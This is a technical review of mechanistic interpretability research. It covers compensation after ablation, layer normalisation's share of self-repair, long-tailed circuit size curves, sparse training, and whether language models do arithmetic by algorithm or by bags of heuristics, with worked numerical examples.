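In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to compensate for an ablation already counteract the main signal in the intact model. On their account, when ablation weakens that signal, these components counteract it less, and no backup components switch on.

They asked four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for a little over half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They called these neurons the core. Every statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted, so they could adjust a core neuron gradually between its values on the two:

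activation = m + λ × (a − m)

Here a is the neuron's normal activation on the statement, and m is the midpoint between a and the neuron's activation on the partner statement. At λ = 1 the neuron is unchanged, at λ = 0 it favours neither verdict, and at λ = −1 it has the value it takes on the partner statement.

This scale also shows how arbitrary an ordinary ablation can be. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 3. Setting the neuron to zero to delete the signal then strongly reverses it, because zero corresponds to λ = −3, which is three times as far from the midpoint as the activation on the false statement.

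At each λ, they measured how much other neurons and attention components contributed to the verdict. They found that the contribution roughly follows a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × λ

The constant "own" is the component's contribution when the core is neutral, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a component a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning it contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and a relay if γ is positive. Of the 81 components they tested downstream of the core, 68 had a γ clearly different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They had selected components whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for other components.

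The fitted lines for three of the counterweights are quite different:

| Neuron | Intact model (λ = 1) | Neutral core (λ = 0) | Swapped core (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 27, neuron 13033 | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 38, neuron 7088 | −0.85 | −0.20 | 0.46 |
| Mistral-7B, layer 24, neuron 4907 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The Qwen neuron fits the description of a counterweight well because it opposes the right verdict in the intact model and opposes it less as the core weakens. The Mistral neuron contributes almost nothing in the intact model and starts to help once the core's signal weakens, which most people would call a dormant backup. It counts as a counterweight only because the definition depends on the slope, not on whether the component ever opposes the answer.

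The backup in Gong and colleagues' proof would count as one too. If q can take values between 0 and 1, b contributes 1 − q, a straight line with a negative slope. So a component can have a fixed response to the main path and still be a backup. Much of this disagreement is about what to call such a component.

It matters whether the response is gradual or has a threshold. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65–91% of the variation at those two values, depending on the model, which is good evidence against a sharp switch in the average response. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a slightly curved line fitted even better, but the curvature was small.

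But those are averages over roughly 500 pairs of statements, and the average could rise smoothly even if a component switched on abruptly at a different λ for each pair. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair varies greatly between tokens, so this possibility is worth testing on individual prompts.

Ahmad and colleagues also applied their method to the IOI circuit, adjusting two of the three name movers. Of the ten later heads that this could affect, seven followed the straight-line law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, the copy suppression head, had the steepest slope at −0.89, seven times the next largest. When the name movers weaken, it has less to suppress. The five backup heads that followed the law had slopes that added up to only −0.31.

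This suggests that reduced suppression explains much of why the model still works without its name movers. It can't be the whole explanation, because holding the backup heads fixed did substantial further damage in Gong and colleagues' experiment. The IOI circuit seems to have both real backups and strong suppression.

Leaving a dormant backup out of a circuit changes the circuit's score very little, but leaving out a component that works against the right answer can push the score above 100%.

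### How much of self-repair is normalisation?

Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to layer normalisation, while Ahmad and colleagues put its share at no more than 4.5%. Gong and colleagues' results suggest a figure in between, but the three percentages describe different things:

| Study | What the researchers did | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Replaced one head's output with its output on unrelated text | Share of the head's direct effect that normalisation restored | About 30% |
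| Gong and colleagues | Ablated three name movers | Share of the backups' increased effect that disappeared when normalisation was held fixed | About 20% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Moved core neurons towards, and past, their values on the opposite statement | Share of the change in three neurons' contributions that normalisation could explain | At most 4.5% |

Even the 30% is ambiguous, because Rushing and Nanda sometimes describe it as a share of self-repair but calculated it as a share of the head's direct effect. If a head's direct effect is 0.5, total self-repair is 0.3 and normalisation supplies 0.15, normalisation restores 30% of the direct effect but accounts for half of the self-repair. They also limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging, and they advise treating the result as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise estimate.

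The low figure from Ahmad and colleagues comes from only three neurons, one in each of three models. Within the natural range of activations, the largest share was 0.6%. But their intervention replaces the core's signal with an opposing one, so it doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream as deletion usually does. They say their limit doesn't apply to deletion.

How important normalisation appears also depends on the score. Rushing and Nanda tracked the correct token's logit, whereas Ahmad and colleagues tracked the difference between the logits for "true" and "false". Suppose the right and wrong answers have logits of 15 and 13, and rescaling raises every logit by 2%. The right answer's logit rises by 0.30, but the difference between the two rises by only 0.04. Normalisation will therefore usually look less important in a test based on logit differences.

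So the 4.5% doesn't contradict the 30%. Neither figure applies directly to a typical circuit test, which ablates many components at once and often measures a logit difference. Researchers could measure how much normalisation contributes in such a test by running it twice, once normally and once with the normalisation factors held at their original values.

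## Is the remainder a long tail of small contributions?

A circuit may fall short of the full model simply because it is too small. Suppose researchers rank a model's connections by importance, then test circuits made of the top 10, the top 100 and the top 1,000. A plot of recovered performance against the number of connections is called a size curve. It usually rises steeply at first, then flattens.

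If the remainder is a long tail of small contributions, each addition to the circuit should close only a little of the gap. If the circuit lacks one important component, the score should level off too early and then jump when that component is added. The revisions to the induction hypothesis looked more like a series of jumps, because three of them raised the score by 27, 14 and 15 points. But each revision let in a group of signals, so a jump could be the sum of many small contributions.

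### A worked example

Suppose the k-th largest contribution is proportional to k^(−1.5). The second-largest is then 35% of the largest, and the hundredth is 0.1% of it. The table compares this power law with a list in which each contribution is 13.4% smaller than the one before.

| Components in the circuit | Power law | Each 13.4% smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 76% | 76% |
| Top 20 | 83% | 94% |
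| Top 100 | 92% | over 99.99% |
| Top 1,000 | 98% | over 99.99% |

Both lists produce smooth curves with diminishing returns, as any list does if the largest contributions come first. A flattening curve is therefore weak evidence of a long tail. What matters is how slowly the remainder shrinks. For the power law,

remainder after n components ≈ 0.77 / √n

so halving the remainder takes four times as many components, and recovering 99% takes about 5,900.

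A missing component looks different. If a circuit has the top 1,000 components except the second-largest, it recovers 84% instead of 98%. Adding the missing component would recover another 13.5 points, while adding the next 9,000 would recover less than 2 in total.

### When contributions don't add up

These percentages are based on the assumptions that each component contributes the same amount whatever else is in the circuit (additivity) and that no contribution is negative.

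A remainder of any size is only the net effect of what the circuit omits, so it can be zero even when the circuit omits components that matter. Suppose a model's helpful components add 5 to the logit difference and its harmful ones subtract 1, for a total of 4. A circuit with four fifths of the helpful contributions and none of the harmful ones also scores 4, so it has no remainder. Adding the other helpful components would raise the score to 125% of the model's, and then adding the harmful ones would bring it back to 100%.

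So the order in which researchers add connections matters. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (*Have Faith in Faithfulness*, 2024) rank connections by the absolute size of their effect, so that harmful ones can enter the circuit too. They point out that ranking connections by how much they help would give better-performing circuits but leave out part of how the model works.

Contributions also don't simply add up when connections interact. In an AND arrangement, two connections have an effect only when both are present, so the curve jumps when the second is added even though both matter equally. A search that overlooks such arrangements will also produce a worse curve. Chen and colleagues found that, among circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections, those from the search that misses AND arrangements were less faithful at the same size.

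### What do measured size curves look like?

Hanna and colleagues plotted size curves for GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections by their count. They tested circuits of 30 to 1,000 connections on six tasks, and went up to 2,000 when none of the smaller circuits was faithful. They compared three ways of ranking connections: EAP, EAP-IG and activation patching, which directly measures the effect of replacing each connection.

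One of their curves jumps clearly. On subject–verb agreement, the EAP circuits recovered essentially nothing until they reached 1,000 connections, partly because EAP scored the connection from the input to the first MLP layer too low, while the other methods ranked it highly. EAP also selected many heads that received no input from the rest of the circuit. The researchers removed these heads before testing, which left nothing in the circuits of 100 and 200 connections. A researcher who saw only the later part of this curve might think the task needed 1,000 connections, but the other methods found faithful circuits with far fewer.

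On the IOI task, circuits based on EAP and EAP-IG instead levelled off at about 60% of the model's logit difference, while those based on activation patching quickly passed 80%. The model was the same, so at least 20 percentage points of the EAP-IG remainder came from a poor choice of connections.

Better searches can also shorten the apparent tail. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) gave every connection an adjustable weight that mixes the original activation with a corrupted one. They trained all the weights together to match the full model with as few connections as possible. On a version of IOI with 30 templates, they compared circuits that kept about 3.4% of GPT-2 small's connections. The KL divergence from the full model was 0.25 for their method, 0.92 for a greedy search and 3.47 for EAP. A measured curve therefore gives only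 an upper limit on how many connections a given score requires.

They also applied their method to CodeLlama-13B, which had to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True". They found one circuit using prompts with instructions and another using prompts with worked examples. They then tested the connections that the two circuits shared. These are the results on prompts with worked examples:

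| Circuit | Connections | Accuracy | Same answer as the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared connections only | 653 | 68.25% | 72.50% |
| Found with worked examples | 1,464 | 87.25% | 91.25% |
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 89.25% | 100% |

The 811 connections that separate the first two circuits add 19 points of accuracy, and the other 3.87 million add only two. Returns probably diminish less sharply than these figures suggest, because the smallest circuit is just an overlap. A search for the best 653 connections would probably reach higher accuracy, which would flatten the early part of the curve.

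The two-point accuracy gap also understates how many answers the omitted connections affect, because the circuit of 1,464 connections disagrees with the model on 8.75% of prompts. If every answer was either true or false, the circuit got about 5.4% of prompts wrong that the model got right, and 3.4% right that the model got wrong.

### The length of the tail depends on the unit

The size of a circuit can depend greatly on whether researchers count heads, connections, neurons or other units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. An MLP layer first computes the activations of its neurons and then mixes them into an output vector. Circuits built from the neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the entries of the output vector.

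After they also adopted a better method of ranking neurons, about 200 were enough to match the full model almost perfectly. Ablating only those 200 removed nearly all of the behaviour. This is good evidence against a long tail of MLP neurons on these prompts, in a model with ordinary dense training. But the prompts came from four simple templates, and the test appears to have left the attention heads intact, so it would not have revealed a tail there.

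### Scoring the whole curve

Mueller and colleagues designed their benchmark so that a method's score would not depend on one choice of circuit size. They test circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and calculate

distance = average of |1 − faithfulness| across circuit sizes

The average is the area between the size curve and a perfect score, so 0 is best. On IOI, EAP-IG scored between 0.01 and 0.04 in four models. On the harder set of school science questions, it scored 0.22 in Llama 3.1 8B.

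The low scores don't rule out a long tail, because the benchmark measures size on a linear scale. Circuits with more than half of the connections make up half of the area, while circuits with less than 1% barely affect the score. If the power law above applied to a model with 32,000 connections, the top 32 would leave 13% of the performance unexplained, but the benchmark score would be only about 0.004. The observed score of 0.22 is far too large for such a tail. It suggests a much heavier tail, a poor ranking, or circuits that overshoot the full model, since the benchmark also counts overshooting as an error.

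The benchmark also gives some evidence against additivity. Measuring each connection's effect exactly, one at a time, gave an excellent score of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small, but a poor one of 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B. A version of EAP-IG, which only estimates those effects, scored 0.01 in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor result: they used fewer examples for the exact measurements, and the effects of single connections may not predict what happens when many change together.

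### Would random connections help as much?

If a circuit improves as it grows, the new connections may contribute to the computation, or the test may be disrupting less of the network. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding the same number of random connections to the original circuit.

Based on the worked example, going from the top 100 to the top 1,000 connections in a model with 32,000 should add about 5.2 points. Adding 900 random connections to the top 100 instead should add about 0.2, because nearly all of them would come from the far end of the tail. If random connections helped almost as much as the ranked ones, the gains would be weak evidence of which connections matter.

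Mueller and colleagues tested circuits made entirely of random connections, which scored between 0.68 and 0.75. A curve that stayed at zero until the circuit had half of the model's connections would score 0.75, so random circuits seem to do almost nothing even when very large. But a random circuit usually lacks an essential connection, such as the one from the input to the first MLP layer. Random connections might be more useful when added to a circuit that already has the essential ones.

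In their completeness test on the IOI circuit, Gong and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind and found that adding the known backup heads helped, while adding eight random heads did not. This suggests that the improvement came from what those specific heads contribute rather than from making the circuit larger. However, the researchers already suspected that the backup heads mattered, so the comparison doesn't test the far end of a tail.

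### Does the tail come from the task or from training?

Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping a computation compact. If two networks predict text equally well and one needs far fewer connections for a task, the other network's extra connections can't all be necessary.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made this comparison at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

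They then wrote 20 tasks that each require a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they pruned the model as follows:

1. They gave every node a switch that either keeps it or fixes it at its average activation over the training data. A node is a very small unit, such as one neuron or one attention channel.
2. They trained the switches to reduce both the loss on the task and the number of nodes kept.
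3. They looked for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer.
4. They counted the nonzero weights connecting the remaining nodes.

In a comparison of a sparse and a dense model with similar losses on the training data, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss, averaged over the tasks. One of the simplest circuits, for closing strings, had 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two neurons detect the opening quotation mark and its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

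This suggests that much of the tail comes from dense training rather than from the tasks. Some of the tail remains under sparse training, because Gao and colleagues could still make the sparse circuits more accurate by adding connections. Their method of counting may also exaggerate the difference between sparse and dense circuits, because they removed nodes rather than individual connections. In a dense model, nearly every pair of nodes in adjacent positions has a nonzero weight between them, so a circuit that keeps 50 channels feeding 50 neurons has 2,500 connections, even if most of the weights are negligible. Removing weak connections directly might shrink the dense circuits considerably.

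### What sparse models can't show about dense ones

A sparse model is a different network from a dense one, so it may perform the same task differently. Finding a 9-connection circuit in a sparse model doesn't show that a dense model contains the same circuit with some clutter around it.

Gao and colleagues offer some evidence that sparse and dense models work similarly. Sparse and dense models predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as dense models trained from different seeds do. They also found that one sparse model computes how deeply nested a list is by averaging a signal over the preceding text. They correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and similarly capable dense models made the same mistakes. But different mechanisms can fail on the same inputs, and neither result measures how many small contributions the dense model uses.

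They also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. These experiments show that the dense model has a signal it can use, but they don't show that the rest of its activity is dispensable.

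Another approach is to retrain a dense model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added a gate to every attention link between two tokens, then trained the model to close as many gates as possible without raising its loss past a set limit. GPT-2 small kept 0.22% of its links, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

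On several tasks, the retrained models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention links than the originals to recover 90% of the logit difference. To copy a sequence of letters, GPT-2 small needed 61 heads before retraining and 9 afterwards.

The reduction was modest in heads but huge in links, which again shows how much the result depends on the unit counted. It also supports the view that an existing model's attention is more spread out than its predictions require. But Draye and colleagues describe the retraining as letting the model reorganise its connections. The 52 heads that became unnecessary may have contributed to the original model's output, in which case a complete explanation of that model would still have to include them.

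It is also unclear how far these results extend to much larger models. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed instability and difficulty with scaling as the main limitations of weight-sparse training. Sparse models may also use different circuits for different wordings of the same task, since circuits for different templates overlapped little in similar sparse models.

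### A theory that predicts many rare skills

Even if training caused no unnecessary spreading, a language model might still need a great many mechanisms. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that models learn separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. Their theory makes three assumptions:

- A model either has a skill or lacks it.
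- Models learn the most useful skills first.
- The frequency with which text calls for a skill follows a power law.

If p is the probability that a random prediction needs the k-th most common skill, then

p ∝ k^−(α+1)

A model that has learned the first n skills does worse only when it needs one of the others. If every skill reduces the loss by the same amount when the model uses it, adding up the probabilities of the missing skills gives

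loss above the minimum ∝ n^−α

This would explain why larger models improve smoothly and predictably. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model with twice as many parameters learns twice as many skills, but the new ones are rarer.

The worked example at the start of this section has the same form, with α = 0.5. Michaud and colleagues measured a much smaller α, 0.083, across six Pythia models of different sizes. If that value is right, the 1,000 most common skills would cover only about 46% of cases, and halving the excess loss would take about 4,200 times as many skills. The remainder left by a hypothesis about a model's behaviour on all text would then have an extremely long tail, and even the last few percent of performance could correspond to a lot of training.

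The evidence for the theory is mixed. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Small networks learned each subtask quite suddenly, while their average loss fell smoothly, as the theory predicts. But the researchers designed the dataset to satisfy the theory's assumptions, so the result shows only that the mechanism can work. For real language models, they grouped predictions that seemed to use the same skill and found only a tentative match with a power law. The largest of the seven Pythia models did not fit the trend. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training.

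### A tail over components or a tail over inputs?

The theory mainly describes a tail over inputs, in which each rare skill matters for only a few predictions. In a tail over components, many components each contribute a little to the same prediction. Both can leave the same average remainder. For example, a circuit that recovers 90% of a model's performance on 1,000 equally weighted prompts might lose 10% on every prompt, or lose everything on 100 prompts and nothing on the others.

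Mixing different kinds of prompts can create a long tail of connections that each matter for only some inputs. Rai and colleagues compared their mixed circuit for arithmetic and entity binding with the circuit for each task. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% belonged to both task circuits, 15% only to the arithmetic circuit, 55% only to the entity-binding circuit, and 2% to neither. The mixed circuit was largely a combination of the two task circuits, and adding more tasks would presumably enlarge it further, even if each prompt needed only a few connections.

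Most circuit tests use one narrow task, which should remove many of the rare skills that ordinary text requires. We therefore can't use the frequency of skills across the internet to predict how long the tail should be for completing a sentence about Mary and John. A long tail on such a task would have to come from differences among its prompts or from many components acting on each prompt.

Michaud and colleagues found signs that many skills can affect a single prediction. They tracked the loss on individual tokens across models of increasing size. On a few tokens the loss dropped suddenly, but on most it improved at several different sizes. If each improvement reflects a new skill, most predictions depend on several skills. That would support a long tail of small contributions from many components, but it wouldn't settle whether those components are fragments of one algorithm or separate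 rules of thumb.

Researchers could distinguish the two kinds of tail by plotting a size curve for each prompt. If the tail is over components, each curve should rise gradually, like the average. If the tail is over inputs, each curve should jump when the circuit grows to include the few connections required for that prompt, and the average would look smooth only because the jumps occur at different circuit sizes.

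## Do models run one algorithm or many heuristics?

An algorithm applies the same steps to every input in its domain. For example, adding the last digits, carrying and then adding the tens works for any pair of two-digit numbers. A bag of heuristics is a collection of rules, each of which is active on only some inputs and may narrow down the answer without determining it.

Whether a model runs one algorithm or many heuristics affects which inputs should have unexplained loss. If a circuit hypothesis leaves out a few independent rules, the unexplained loss should appear on the inputs those rules cover, but if it leaves out a step that every input needs, the loss should appear on every input.

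### How partial rules can settle a sum

Suppose a model has four rules that are active on 36 + 59, and each one adds a point to every number that fits it:

- The result is between 88 and 97.
- The result ends in 5, because the operands end in 6 and 9.
- The result is odd, because one operand is even and the other is odd.
- The result is between 80 and 98, because one operand is in the 30s and the other is in the 50s.

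| Candidate | 88 to 97 | Ends in 5 | Odd | 80 to 98 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 93 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 85 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 94 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 105 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

No single rule gives the answer, but 95 has the highest total. Without the last-digit rule, 95 ties with 89, 91, 93 and 97. Without the narrower range rule, it ties with 85. If either of the other two rules is removed, 95 still has the highest total, so a test that removed one rule at a time could make both look unnecessary.

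### The case for a bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models do arithmetic in roughly this way. The team studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and the Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Their prompts were short problems using the four basic operations, such as "226 − 68 =". They kept only problems that the model answered correctly and in which every number was a single token.

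Resampling one component at a time revealed the arithmetic circuit. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the final position, where MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. With every component outside the circuit mean-ablated, the circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96.

The circuit's 96% score depends on the right answer's logit as a share of the highest logit, rescaled so that the fully ablated model scores 0. It is not the percentage of problems the circuit answered correctly. If the right answer has a logit of 24 and a wrong answer has 25, the share is 0.96, but the model still gives the wrong answer.

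In the later MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness. The researchers listed simple rules, such as "the first operand is even", and counted a neuron as matching a rule if the problems that most activated it overlapped by more than 60% with the problems that fit the rule. Of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one rule. For example, one neuron in layer 24 activates strongly when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes numbers in that range more likely. The 91% counts neurons and doesn't measure how much of the model's performance the rules explain. It also depends on which rules the researchers chose to list.

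In the first of two knockout tests that supported the account, the researchers set every neuron matching a given rule to zero, then compared accuracy on problems that fit the rule with accuracy on problems that didn't. Accuracy on the matching problems fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and for most rules it fell less on the others. The researchers suggest that accuracy didn't fall further because several rules support each answer, and because some neurons don't respond to every problem that fits their rule.

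For each problem in the second test, they removed the best-matching neurons from all the rules that applied. This did much more damage than removing the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply.

When the researchers compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones, the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, so the model's mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. But together those neurons raised the right answer's logit slightly less than the matching neurons did when the model answered correctly.

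They also followed Pythia-6.9B through training, starting at step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint they found with good arithmetic. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons that would remain in the set at the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution to accuracy. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero throughout, so the model probably didn't rely on a different mechanism earlier in this period, though it could have before step 23,000.

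### Do the same neurons work in other formats?

Later research supports the importance of these neurons but is less clear about what they do. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) wrote each problem as a plain sum, a word problem and Python code. In three Llama 3 models, a core set of neurons was important in all three formats, whereas GPT-2 small used different circuits for different grammar templates.

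Sometimes a model solved a problem in one format but not in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed run corrected more than 97% of these failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures came from the state of a shared circuit rather than separate circuits. The repair rate is weaker evidence for this than it seems. By the later layers, the successful run has already computed the answer, so copying its activations may simply transfer that answer. The formats could still differ in the attention heads and earlier layers, which these experiments did not alter.

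In their counts for plain sums in Llama 3 8B, about 79% of the rule labels describe the result rather than the operands. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 might help calculate the sum, or it might help turn a sum that earlier neurons have already calculated into the right output token.

### Modular addition as the clean case

Modular addition gives the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number n. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 is 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how small transformers trained on this task produce their answers, and they confirmed the explanation with ablations. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) calls the method the "trigonometric" algorithm. It has three steps:

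1. The network converts a and b into angles, 2πka/n and 2πkb/n, for several frequencies k. It represents each angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines these into the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. For each frequency, it gives every possible answer c a score proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n), then adds up the scores.

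The right answer gets the highest possible score at every frequency, but one frequency may barely separate it from the alternatives. If n is 113 and k is 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbour scores 0.998. Adding a second frequency, k = 40, raises the right answer's score to 2 and lowers its neighbour's to 0.39. An answer three places away still scores 1.91, so the network needs a few more frequencies.

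This explanation leaves very little unexplained. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports that networks still solved the task when the experimenters kept only the average of the MLP activations and five of their Fourier components, which are repeating waves over the possible inputs. The networks also needed those components. *Assign and Add* (2026) found a near-perfect match between the waves that the theory predicts and the inputs to a trained network's neurons.

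Earlier in training, memorisation can produce a remainder. Nanda and colleagues found that the network first memorises examples, then forms the general circuit, and finally loses the memorised part. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) says that until the memorised part is gone, it adds noise that hampers the general algorithm. A hypothesis that included only the algorithm would therefore leave a remainder at that stage, and the circuit alone might do better than the full network.

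Even in this clean case, an individual neuron can look like a heuristic. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) reports that in trained networks with one to four layers, neurons are active only for certain sets of answers. The paper compares this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 are enough to identify any number below 91. If the first remainder is 3, the number could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If the second is 10, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is in both lists.

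The sets in trained networks are approximate but work in the same way, so a general rule can emerge from partial ones. McCracken and colleagues also prove that, if each neuron follows a single wave, the number of frequencies needed to clearly separate the right answer from the others grows only with the logarithm of n.

### Is ordinary addition as regular?

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that larger models add in a similar way. They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent a number as a kind of helix, made up of a straight line for its size and circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit. Under their proposal, the model adds two numbers by combining their helices into the helix for the sum.

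"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" looks most closely at GPT-J, using numbers from 0 to 99. One experiment ran the model on a problem with the wrong first number, then inserted either the real activation for the right number or a fitted helix's approximation of it. At its best layer, the helix had 86% of the effect of the real activation. The model still solved 80% of the problems when only 1% of the neurons were kept and the rest were mean-ablated.

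When they also replaced the inputs to those neurons with fitted waves, the model did about 75% as well as with the real inputs. If that ratio holds for the whole 1%, the fitted version solves about 60% of the problems. Their formula has 27 adjustable numbers per neuron, so a good fit shows that the neurons respond periodically but is weaker evidence for the whole algorithm.

Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the central step, in which the network combines the two helices. They acknowledge that the algorithm "could be one method of an ensemble". The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama than in the other models. For integer division, multiplication by 1.5, and a simple equation, the helix did worse than a generic fit.

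*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes something closer to the worked example at the start of this section. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path produces an approximate sum, near 92, and another produces the last digit, 5. Together these give 95. The second path includes features that act as a memorised table of one-digit sums. To trace these paths, the researchers replaced the model's MLP neurons with features that are easier to interpret, a method developed in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues).

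The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in some tables and academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the year a journal published its 36th volume. The journal was founded in 1960, so the answer was 1959 + 36, or 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. This suggests the model reuses the same step in very different contexts, as one would expect of an algorithm.

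Lindsey and colleagues don't report what percentage of Haiku's addition these paths explain. They say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) also argues that heuristics are not the whole explanation, because it found separate groups of neurons for each digit position in a wide range of models.

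### Two descriptions of the same neurons

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that the two accounts can describe the same neurons. They identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that help calculate sums. These neurons fall into groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 as the sum increases. Within each group, the neurons' outputs combine into a vector that points to the sum's position on a circle with the group's period.

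Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP layer to zero left it at 86%. Both tests left the rest of the model intact, so the results measure what one layer contributes to addition.

Many of these neurons would probably match individual rules on Nikankin and colleagues' list. A neuron with period 5 looks like a remainder rule, and one with period 10 looks like a last-digit rule. A neuron with period 100 completes only one cycle over sums from 0 to 99, so it can look like a range rule.

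A collection of partial rules can therefore be an algorithm if the rules cover the inputs systematically and the network combines them the same way each time. Classifying neurons one by one doesn't test either condition. The evidence from Feucht and colleagues suggests that these 28 neurons meet both conditions reasonably well.

The structured account may not apply to all arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues classified thousands of neurons across 16 layers, and many of these may be less orderly. The account is also weaker for multiplication and division, where the helix fits less well and Naganna and colleagues found that faithfulness rose more gradually as they added neurons.

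Even for addition, different models may use different methods. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained from scratch on addition, the tokenizer determines whether Fourier structure emerges. If each number is a single token, several strategies work, and the representations the model learns depend on the optimizer, the procedure that updates its weights.

For some tasks, a bag of rules may even be the natural algorithm. A move in Othello is legal if it traps the opponent's pieces along at least one line. A model with a reliable detector for every possible line would therefore always identify the legal moves.

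In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues studied a transformer trained to predict legal Othello moves. In one layer, short logical rules explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They then removed the neurons for particular line patterns. For squares outside the centre of the board, this cut a move's probability by at least 90% in 34% of cases where the chosen pattern made the move legal, but in only 8% of cases where a different pattern did. They think the effect was limited because the model has other mechanisms they haven't found.

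### Which inputs fail?

The two accounts make different predictions about mistakes:

| | Independent heuristics | One algorithm built from partial rules |
|---|---|---|
| After removing a component | The model fails on inputs that its rule covers, and the kind of mistake varies | The model makes the same kind of mistake wherever it uses that component |
| Outside the tested range | The model fails where no rule applies | The model keeps working, or its mistakes follow a regular pattern |

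Nikankin and colleagues' first knockout test can't easily distinguish these accounts. A neuron that is active only for even sums could be part of either, and removing it would mainly affect even sums in both cases.

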